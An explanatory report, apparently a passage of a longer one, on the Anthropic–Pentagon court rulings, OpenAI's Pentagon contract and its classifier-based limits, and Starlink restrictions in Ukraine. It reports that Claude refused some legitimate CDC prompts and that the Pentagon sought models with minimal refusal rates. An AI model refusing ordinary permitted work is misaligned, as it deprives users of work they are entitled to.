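Michael mainly argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the Pentagon had broken one of the company's limits. Anthropic answered with declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public-sector work, and the government offered no evidence against their technical account.

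According to them, Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts. It also cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed it. The installed model is static, and Anthropic cannot patch it as it would ordinary software. To change Claude's behaviour, the company has to train a new model to replace the old one. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test the replacement before they approve it, and Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests.

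The government's position shifted in response. On 17 March, Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" (DoW is the Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon).

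The worry about new versions is more serious. Testers give a model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. This should reveal a model that often refuses to analyse intercepted messages, but it could miss a refusal that occurs only in situations nobody tested. The government pointed to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff found in 2025 that Claude refused some of their prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this. The case shows that safeguards can obstruct legitimate government work, but it doesn't show that the military's version had the same fault, because the agency was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov.

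Microsoft could disable an Israeli unit's accounts because it ran the servers, but Anthropic could not have done the same to an American unit. This undermines the fear that Anthropic could shut Claude off remotely, but it also made the company's two bans weak. Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas asked why Anthropic did not build the ban on lethal autonomous warfare into the model. The company's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that this was not currently possible, according to Courthouse News.

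### The argument against a supplier's veto

The Pentagon has a good argument even without a remote switch. Commanders need to know before an operation which tools they can use and for what, and Anthropic's two bans are broad enough to leave them in doubt. For example, analysts who intercept foreign communications also collect some from Americans, and at some scale a critic would call that mass surveillance. A defence against a swarm of drones may have to fire faster than a person can approve each shot. If the supplier helps decide whether such uses are allowed, a private company influences a military decision. Voters cannot remove its executives, who may not know the classified facts and do not answer for the soldiers or civilians who die if a defence fails. Hegseth described this as "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

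One of Anthropic's proposals gave this argument some support. Michael declared that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, the company's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic in real time to request an exception to one of its bans. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer under attack cannot wait for a company's approval. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions, but this one is substantial if Michael's account is accurate.

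The government also argued that AI requires more trust than other equipment. James Harlow, its lawyer at the July hearing, said the army can take a rifle apart to check that it meets the specification. Nobody can inspect a large model this way, and the supplier could add an undisclosed restriction with each update. On this view, an executive who asks whether a live operation is right might later build that moral judgement into the product.

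Thayer (2026) criticised Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". The criticism appeared in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank.

These are strong reasons for the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from another company, but weaker reasons to call Anthropic a security risk. The Pentagon had known about both bans since it began using Claude, and Amodei had offered to help it stop using Claude. An "any lawful use" clause would not have prevented hidden restrictions either, because a company can sign the clause and still train its model to refuse. The government admitted this when it told Lin that the danger existed "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". The clause establishes who decides how the model may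 be used, but the Pentagon still has to test whether the model will work.

### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Anthropic had to file two lawsuits because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from a 2010 law on the security of military computer systems. Anthropic challenged its use in Lin's court in San Francisco. Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March and gave final judgment on 27 August.

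Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national-security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function into it or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as a law against covert acts. Openly insisting on a contract term is different, and she saw no reason to suspect that Anthropic would turn to sabotage. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model, so its case rested on its lack of trust in the company. Lin thought that could not be enough, because the secretary could then apply the label to any supplier he found arrogant or difficult.

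She also found that Hegseth had skipped safeguards Congress built into the law. The law required him to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and to explain to congressional committees which ones he had considered. He sent the committees six identical letters without this explanation. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

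On free speech, Lin relied on officials' own words to conclude that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "rhetoric" in a post, and Michael had written that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". By contrast, the same two bans had caused no security concern for about two years, during which Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

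In Lin's view, the government had also denied Anthropic due process by taking away its right to compete for federal work without first giving it a chance to respond. She saw signs that the security rationale was a pretext. Michael had written his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result, and had then emailed Amodei about a deal. The government was also discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, in several sensitive areas.

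Lin's ruling protected Anthropic from punishment for its position, but the company did not win on everything. Lin rejected its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and she dismissed some claims against agencies that had taken no final action. Most importantly, she did not order the Pentagon to use Claude or accept the two bans. The Pentagon could still end its contracts lawfully and choose another supplier.

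### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

The other statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under this law, only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges to exclusions. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed possible financial harm to one company against having courts manage military AI purchases "during an active military conflict".

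On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one (No. 26-1049), in an opinion written by Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Bot Mutiny summarises the opinion as saying that the threat under the 2018 law can come from "any person" who might "manipulate" how a product is built or runs and so keep it from working. Katsas held that this requires no bad motive. He had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

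That reading allowed Katsas to uphold the exclusion without finding that Anthropic had a remote switch. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and Katsas wrote that the Pentagon cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". He found it deeply sobering that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). He also accepted that Hegseth could exclude Anthropic altogether instead of examining every contractor's uses of Claude.

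On procedure, the majority found that any failure to give notice had done no harm. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, the company replied, and Hegseth rejected its objections on 3 June. Because those objections had failed, Anthropic could not show that an earlier chance to respond would have helped. The majority also thought the need for speed justified hearing the company afterwards.

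Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning on free speech. The judges agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for limits since its founding, yet the Pentagon took no action against it in 2024 or 2025. The Pentagon awarded it the July 2025 agreement, sought to expand the relationship, and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January. It acted only when Anthropic gave its final refusal of the contract term.

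Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so it covers only deliberate subversion and deceit, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" the government dislikes. She added that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Because she thought the law did not cover Anthropic, she did not address the free-speech claim.

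The majority's reading could cover every developer of advanced models, because they all train their models to behave in some ways and not others, and most train them to refuse certain requests. If such training counts as manipulation whatever the motive, a supplier's main remaining protection is the secretary's judgement about which risks matter. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

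### How far the rulings conflict

| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the 2018 act |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also manipulation, with no bad motive required |
| Measures reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation | Exclusion under the 2018 act |
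| Reason for the measures | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

The courts' readings of the statutes are compatible. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. But the courts disagree about why the government acted, and this can't be settled from the timeline. Amodei's statement of 26 February was both the final refusal and a public criticism, so the government's later actions could have been a reaction to either.

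The courts were also judging different measures. A refused contract term can explain why the Pentagon would stop using Claude and want its contractors to do the same. It does not explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop, or why Hegseth tried to ban private companies from unrelated business with Anthropic. Only Lin had to account for those measures. Her explanation is more convincing for the wider campaign, though the D.C. Circuit majority's is plausible for the Pentagon's own exclusion of Anthropic.

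### Where the appeals stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, with the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

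In the California case, the government appealed Lin's provisional order in April. Both sides then asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. Bot Mutiny cites WIRED's prediction that both rulings will face years of appeals.

Anthropic remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain until a court changes the September ruling, even though Lin set aside the other designation. Government lawyers told Lin in July that the Pentagon would finish phasing out Claude by 30 September. Anthropic's lawyer said that most civilian agencies were still working with the company at that point, and that two had paused their contracts.

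Contractors may go further than the law requires. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Blank Rome, lists possible responses, including assessing whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that depends on the Pentagon may decide that any use of Claude is not worth the risk, which would give Hegseth part of the boycott that Lin ruled unlawful.

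## OpenAI at the Pentagon: limits enforced through the cloud

OpenAI banned military use of its models until January 2024. On 27 February 2026, hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "all lawful purposes". The company says three uses remain off limits: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two bans once the Pentagon had installed Claude. OpenAI says it can enforce its limits because its models stay in the cloud, where it runs the safeguards itself.

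### From a ban to Africa Command

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company then rewrote it without an announcement, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed. The new version prohibited customers from harming people, for example by developing or using weapons, but no longer mentioned the military. A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted a clearer document and the chance to discuss some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He would not say whether the rule against harm covered all military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the wording left room to support military operations as long as the product did not itself count as a weapon.

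OpenAI could make this amendment without any customer's consent. The armed forces could already buy its technology through Microsoft, which began selling GPT-4 to defence customers in June 2023, seven months before OpenAI lifted its ban. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft's contracts required these customers to follow OpenAI's policy.

Africa Command, which oversees US military operations across most of Africa, also bought through Microsoft. In a document dated 30 September 2024, it justified buying Microsoft's Azure cloud without considering other vendors, and listed "OpenAI tools" among the features it needed. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* reports that the purchase covered cloud services in general and was worth less than $15 million. The command wanted to extract "actionable insights from vast amounts of data", but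 did not specify which data. OpenAI replied that it had no partnership with Africa Command and referred questions to Microsoft, leaving it unclear who, if anyone, was checking the command's use against OpenAI's policy.

OpenAI soon began selling directly to the military. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a $200 million prototype agreement, identified by DefenseScoop as an other transaction agreement. The actual commitment was far smaller, at just under $2 million according to the contract database HigherGov. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a version of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The agreement on classified networks followed less than three weeks later.

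At first, outsiders could not tell what kind of contract OpenAI had signed. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on more than 400 pages the outlet obtained through a lawsuit, indicates that the contract amends the 2025 prototype agreement. If so, the Contract Disputes Act does not apply, and OpenAI has only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI has not published those remedies and has said only that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms.

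### What the February text forbids

OpenAI published excerpts from the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The excerpts allow the Pentagon to use the system for all lawful purposes and then set limits, most of which refer back to the law.

OpenAI's public promise rules out using its system "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Under the contract, the system may not "independently direct" such weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control, the disclosed text does not forbid the use. Similarly, the limit on high-stakes decisions covers only those that existing rules require a human to approve.

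The February text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. This limit was weak because almost any official programme has some constraints, and the Pentagon could argue that information sold by data brokers is not private. Fortune (2026) reported that AI can combine records of a person's location, finances and search history into a comprehensive picture of their life, and that the legality of analysing Americans' data on this scale is unclear.

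Users boycotted ChatGPT, and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the deal had been "rushed". According to TechRadar, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown conceded that the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered". On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences.

### The qualifiers in the March text

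The first new sentence forbids the Pentagon to "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the second, the Pentagon says it understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data bought from companies. The contract is stricter here than OpenAI's public promise, which covers only "mass" surveillance. But the ban begins "Consistent with applicable laws", followed by a list that includes the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA).

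These opening words could mean that the ban is consistent with the law but stands on its own. They could also mean that it bans only surveillance that the law already prohibits. Tillipman favours the second reading, because the rest of the agreement also defines its limits by reference to legal authorities that the government interprets.

OpenAI's best argument for the first reading is the mention of bought data. No court has ruled on whether the government may legally buy such data, and the government treats its purchases as lawful. A ban on only illegal surveillance would therefore do little about bought data, so there would have been little reason to mention it. A court might accept this argument, but the Pentagon would apply its own reading in the meantime.

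The word "intentionally" narrows the ban further. Laperruque (2026) explains in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* that intelligence agencies generally describe the collection of Americans' data as incidental to some other aim. US Special Operations Command, for example, bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one percent of them were American, the purchase covered nearly a million Americans, even if the command didn't set out to track them. An analyst who asked a model to find suspicious journeys in that data could likewise say that any tracking of Americans was unintentional.

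The word "surveillance" is also ambiguous. For more than a decade, the government has argued in disputes over FISA that surveillance means collecting communications, not searching them afterwards, and analysts would mostly use a language model for searching. "Tracking" and "monitoring" might cover such searches, but the laws named in the contract do not generally define either word, and OpenAI has not mentioned a definition in the contract.

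Tillipman suggests two ways to fix the clause. The parties could define domestic surveillance to cover foreseeable incidental results, or they could set a procedure to follow whenever such a result occurs. The second would suit a cloud system, because software could flag an answer that names an American and send it for review.

### Law "as they exist today"

An agreement that relies on existing rules becomes weaker if the government relaxes them. OpenAI says its contract avoids this by referring to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would have to follow the current standards even if those laws or policies changed.

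The published excerpts give little support for this claim. They give a version date for only one Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, dated 25 January 2023. That date appears in a sentence about testing, while the limit on directing weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date. The years attached to the surveillance statutes are the years Congress passed them, so they do not show which version applies. A clause elsewhere in the contract may set a date for all these laws and policies, but OpenAI has not published one.

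The Astral Codex Ten post *All Lawful Use* quotes OpenAI's national security lead as saying the company "intended" the phrase to refer to the law at the time of signing. The post objects that contract law does not usually work this way. It adds that the distinction between laws and policies matters because only Congress can change a statute, while the Pentagon can rewrite its own policies whenever it likes.

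Even a successful freeze would preserve only the text of the rules. Government lawyers could still reinterpret a statute, and on national security they often do so in secret. Laperruque cites Justice Department memos from 2001 that declared dragnet surveillance of Americans legal. The government later withdrew them as unsound, but until then officials treated them as the law.

### Keeping out the NSA

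OpenAI also said on 2 March that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the company's services. Serving them would require a new agreement. This limit depends on who the user is, which makes it easier to enforce in the cloud than a limit on what the services are used for. OpenAI or the Pentagon can refuse to give NSA staff accounts without having to determine why an analyst wants a document translated.

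However, the exclusion appears in OpenAI's summary of the changes, not in the contract language it quoted. Laperruque asks what happens in a joint task force that includes intelligence staff, or when an intelligence agency asks another part of the Pentagon to run a task on its behalf. In the second case, every account would belong to a permitted user, but the NSA would still get the result. The promise of a "new agreement" also means OpenAI could admit the agencies later by amendment.

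Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, found that OpenAI already had a $3.5 million contract with the military's cyberwarfare branch when it announced the exclusion. The contract does not breach the exclusion, because Cyber Command is a combatant command, and the record on HigherGov describes the work only as "AI platform training". But Cyber Command may well share analysis with the NSA, since the two have shared a commander. Paul Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, once led both at the same time.

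### How the cloud controls work

Under this agreement, an officer's request goes to a data centre where the model runs. The officer receives an answer but never gets a copy of the model. OpenAI says it will not install its models on "edge devices", such as the computer inside a drone.

The request then passes through what OpenAI calls its safety stack. The model is trained to refuse some requests, and classifiers check for forbidden uses. OpenAI has not published what its military classifiers check for, or whether they block a suspicious request or only report it, but it says it can update them. If officers found a new way to obtain a forbidden analysis, the company could train a classifier to recognise it without retraining the main model.

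As a last layer of enforcement, OpenAI promises that engineers with security clearances will work alongside the government and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". It has not explained whether they read individual requests, see only alerts, or can suspend an account. The "System Oversight" section of the contract amendment of 27 February might answer some of these questions, but the government blacked it out completely. According to The Intercept, the amendment assigns the engineers to help government staff put the system to use, and allows OpenAI to send them to combatant commands. The engineers are therefore partly a support team, and Microsoft's experience with Unit 8200 suggests that employees who work closely with a military customer are not always a reliable check on it.

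Anthropic could neither monitor nor update the copies of Claude that the Pentagon and its contractors had installed. If OpenAI's account is accurate, OpenAI can detect some forbidden uses and respond much faster than Anthropic could.

OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, so cloud-only supply rules them out. This is true of a drone that must keep fighting after losing its connection. But a model in a data centre could select targets for drones that stay connected, and only the contract and the safety stack could then prevent this. A classifier also cannot monitor how an answer is used after it leaves the system.

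The Pentagon's position is also contradictory. It excluded Anthropic partly because it feared the company might disable Claude during an operation, yet OpenAI, by its own description, could block requests at any moment by updating a classifier. Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's structure because it removed the risk of a mid-operation shutdown. Technically, the structure increases that risk, so OpenAI's acceptance of "all lawful purposes", rather than its architecture, probably reassured the Pentagon.

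### When a classifier blocks a lawful use

The contract allows all lawful purposes, while OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack. The two could conflict if an officer asked for something that Pentagon lawyers considered legal and OpenAI's classifier blocked it. Tillipman asked in March 2026 which provision would prevail, and the published text does not settle this.

Each side could find support in the same sentence. It requires use to be consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols", and OpenAI could argue that its classifiers are such protocols, though a new classifier would hardly count as well established. The sentence also mentions "operational requirements", which the Pentagon could cite to have the block removed. In a January memo, Hegseth told officials to use models free of policy constraints on lawful military uses, which shows that the Pentagon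 wants such blocks removed.

Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. On this account, OpenAI's discretion depends at least as much on the quality of its models as on the contract.

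Documents released in September show that the Pentagon had already tried to reduce refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract version P00003, which called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which OpenAI and the Pentagon signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted a version with that number. OpenAI says that the released text was an early draft, that the company rejected the clause, and that the final contract does not contain it.

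The evidence on whether the clause was in the signed contract is mixed. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then retracted this hours later, after the outlet had contacted OpenAI. But the signature page does not prove that the clause survived, because the parties could have changed the text and kept the same number. The Pentagon has not released the signed contract, which would settle the question. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse requests.

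### OpenAI's defence and its critics

OpenAI says its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It argues that other laboratories weakened their models' safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. Claude Gov's weaker real-time safeguards partly support this claim. OpenAI also says it asked the Pentagon to offer all AI companies the same terms and to resolve the dispute with Anthropic.

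Critics reply that the public has to take most of this on trust. The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI had released only snippets of the deal. Laperruque asks why the Pentagon would accept the same restrictions it had just rejected from Anthropic, supposedly with stronger enforcement. The Pentagon probably accepted OpenAI's restrictions because they differ from Anthropic's. Anthropic wanted to prohibit the two uses even where they were legal, whereas OpenAI tied its limits to the law and left the Pentagon to interpret it.

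OpenAI thus seems to have the stronger technical controls but the weaker contract. This would be a good trade if OpenAI were allowed to use those controls to block a lawful request, but the contract leaves that unclear.

### Eight companies on classified networks

The Pentagon soon had several alternatives to OpenAI. Google's agreement of April 2026 reportedly gives Google much less control than OpenAI has. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI keeps discretion over its own. The contract also reportedly gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". The Information, a technology news site, reported these details, and Reuters said in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post that it could not verify them.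 If they are correct, Google's contract settles in the Pentagon's favour the question that OpenAI's contract leaves open.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to use AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later (Breaking Defense, 2026). It described the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use" but did not publish the contracts. A Senate letter of 2 July criticized it for releasing "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" (Office of Senator Warren, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026).

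Some of these companies cannot control their products the way OpenAI says it controls its own. DW describes Reflection as a start-up that makes open-source AI. A customer with a copy of an open model can run it on its own servers and retrain it or remove its filters, and the developer may never find out. After the Google deal, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it was a priority to avoid depending on a single vendor, Tom's Hardware reported. Several suppliers are on the same networks, so an officer whose request OpenAI blocks may be able to send it to another company's model.

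The Intercept found no oversight section like OpenAI's in the documents it received on xAI and Google. This is only weak evidence that those companies have no such section, because the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks.

### New principles, and no public test

In July OpenAI published national security principles that also apply to its existing Pentagon work, according to its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). OpenAI's policy once banned "military and warfare", but the company now accepts offensive military operations in principle and calls targeting "not categorically disallowed". Systems that automate much of the targeting need closer scrutiny.

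OpenAI's principles require "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force, but not a human decision on every action. People can instead decide in advance what type of target a system may attack, where and for how long, so a weapon that selected its own targets within those limits might comply. OpenAI says the principles are consistent with its contractual ban on directing autonomous weapons. That is true if the ban applies only where existing rules require human control, but a reader of the short public version would expect the ban to be stricter.

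The principles close one gap on surveillance by covering the analysis of data as well as its collection. They also forbid using AI to retaliate against people for exercising their rights, to fabricate evidence, or to infer sensitive traits and use them against people. But the general ban on collecting, analysing and monitoring covers only "unauthorized or unconstrained" activity, which is similar to the February wording. OpenAI also acknowledges that its visibility may "appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive environments. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier claim that it could independently verify whether the Pentagon crossed its red lines.

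ChatGPT became available on GenAI.mil on 31 August, when the platform had 1.7 million users, according to Fortune (2026). This version handles only unclassified work, and Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI ChatGPT Mil Rolls Out on US Department of War GenAI.mil Platform* reported that separate efforts for classified networks were still under way. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) explains that the NSA helped test the platform's security, which is different from using ChatGPT for intelligence.

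In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described the July principles as the company's current limits. Nobody has publicly reported a classifier stopping a military request, OpenAI's staff finding a breach, or the Pentagon demanding that the company lift a block. The controls may be working without public reports of it, or officers may not yet have asked for anything that would trigger them.

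## Starlink in Ukraine: limits built into the network

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, is not an AI system, but it is the most thorough test of technical gating. There is no public record of OpenAI's classifiers stopping a military request. Starlink's operators, however, have limited service in Ukraine by area, device and speed since 2022, and Ukrainian soldiers and officials have described what stopped working.

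### From donated internet to guided drones

SpaceX donated terminals and service to Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. A terminal is a portable antenna that connects to passing satellites, so it works where the phone network does not. A year later Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, told a conference in Washington that the company had been glad to provide connectivity, but the service "was never intended to be weaponized". She said the Ukrainians had used it in ways that were "unintentional and not part of any agreement" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

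By then, soldiers were using the satellite links to locate the enemy and aim long-range artillery, according to Fortune (2023). Later, the army mounted terminals on the drones themselves. An ordinary radio link weakens with distance and is easy to jam, whereas a pilot can steer a drone with a satellite terminal from far away. In *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, Cook (2026) writes that pilots mainly use the terminals to ram interceptor drones into Russian attack drones and to strike depots and command posts up to 125 miles (200 km) from the front.

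Musk says that offensive strikes are "explicitly a violation" of Starlink's terms, which he describes as allowing "civilian or defensive use". But the terms quoted in Silverman (2026), *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*, describe the service as "not designed or intended" for weapons, whether offensive or defensive. This wording does not expressly forbid anything, and it places an interceptor drone outside the intended use as much as a bomber. The terms that came with the first donated terminals are not public, so it is hard to say whether Ukraine's early use breached them or only surprised the supplier.

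### What the operator can measure

A satellite operator has to know roughly where a terminal is to serve it. SpaceX divides the ground into hexagonal cells and can switch coverage on or off in each one. It can also calculate a terminal's speed from its changing position. Speed limits are an ordinary commercial term, and Starlink sells aviation plans named after limits of 300 and 450 miles per hour. Each terminal also has an identity that SpaceX can link to an account.

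The operator can combine these measurements, for example by cutting off every terminal that moves faster than a set speed unless its account is on a list. Microsoft had to rely on identity alone when it disabled the accounts of an Israeli intelligence unit.

None of these measurements shows what a terminal is being used for. A terminal moving along a road at 120 km/h could be on an ambulance or on a drone chasing an ambulance.

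### Crimea and Kherson in 2022

The first dispute was over where Starlink worked. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near the coast of Russian-occupied Crimea, and that Ukrainian sea drones on their way to attack the Russian fleet lost their connection. Musk replied that the area had never had coverage and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it, and Isaacson accepted this correction. The attack failed in both accounts, but in Musk's account SpaceX kept an existing limit rather than withdrawing a service the Ukrainians already had.

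This explanation does not fit Kherson, a region Ukraine was trying to retake that year. A Reuters investigation, republished by Insurance Journal (2025), cites three people familiar with an order from Musk to cut coverage in areas including Kherson and parts of Donetsk province. Staff complied and deactivated at least 100 terminals, whose cells went dark on the company's internal map.

A coverage cut disconnects everyone in the cell, including medics reporting casualties and commanders ordering a unit to withdraw, as well as drone operators. They can do little about it except move or find another way to communicate. A map of permitted areas also goes out of date when an army advances, so troops can lose service as they gain ground.

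### The 2023 curbs and the Pentagon contract

In February 2023 Shotwell said that SpaceX had taken steps to stop Ukraine's military from controlling drones through Starlink (Roulette, 2023, *SpaceX curbed Ukraine's use of Starlink internet for drones*). She did not specify the steps, so it is impossible to tell which drones lost their links, or whether the curbs also affected unarmed drones searching for wounded soldiers.

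Whatever SpaceX did to limit drone use, the effect did not last, since Ukrainian drones were relying on its satellites by 2026. Users may have found a way around the curbs, SpaceX may have relaxed them, or the Pentagon may have bought broader permission. SpaceX had already pressed the US government to pay more of the cost, and the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, inferred from the continued service that the government had agreed to pay at least some of it. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine but withheld the terms.

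Ukraine later gained access to Starshield, a more secure version for governments that uses the same satellites. This became known in December 2024, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). The outlet cites a journalist's sources as saying that the current contract runs until April 2027 and that Germany pays for it. Musk says the US government owns and controls the Starshield systems. Ukraine therefore depends on an American company's network that it does not control and reportedly does not pay for, and it may not be a party to the contract.

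SpaceX designed Starshield for military customers, so the weaponry clause in Starlink's consumer terms need not apply to it. But Starshield seems to have its own conditions. In October 2026, US Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth pointed to Starshield's "terms of service" when asked about limits on Ukraine's use (Carter, 2026, *Hegseth points to Starshield 'terms of service' in Ukraine speed cap dispute*).

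### Shutting out Russian drones in early 2026

SpaceX has never officially sold Starlink in Russia. But reports emerged in 2024 that Russian troops in occupied Ukraine were using terminals imported through third countries and registered to front men, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The troops first used the terminals for internet access and to relay video from drones. By the end of 2025 they were attaching antennas to drones that could hit targets 80 km behind the front. One Russian unit used such drones against moving vehicles on the highway that supplies Ukrainian forces in the western Donbas.

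The location limit could not solve this problem, because both armies were operating over the same ground. On 27 January 2026, Russia struck a civilian train, reportedly with Starlink-equipped drones. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, then asked SpaceX for help, and the company responded within days.

The emergency measure was a speed limit. The Record cites a Ukrainian military outlet that put the preliminary threshold at around 75 km/h. Russian strike drones usually fly faster than that, so their operators would lose control of them in flight. The limit was quick to introduce because it did not require a list of Russian terminals, but it also affected Ukrainian vehicles and drones moving faster than the threshold.

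To make the restriction more selective, Ukraine's government ordered a whitelist that allowed only registered terminals to work in the country. The Ministry of Defence's *Countering russian drones* explained to civilians and businesses how to register. Military units had a separate, secure channel and did not have to disclose their account details. Special accounts also exempted military users from the speed limit, so Ukrainian drones could fly faster than Russian ones on the same network.

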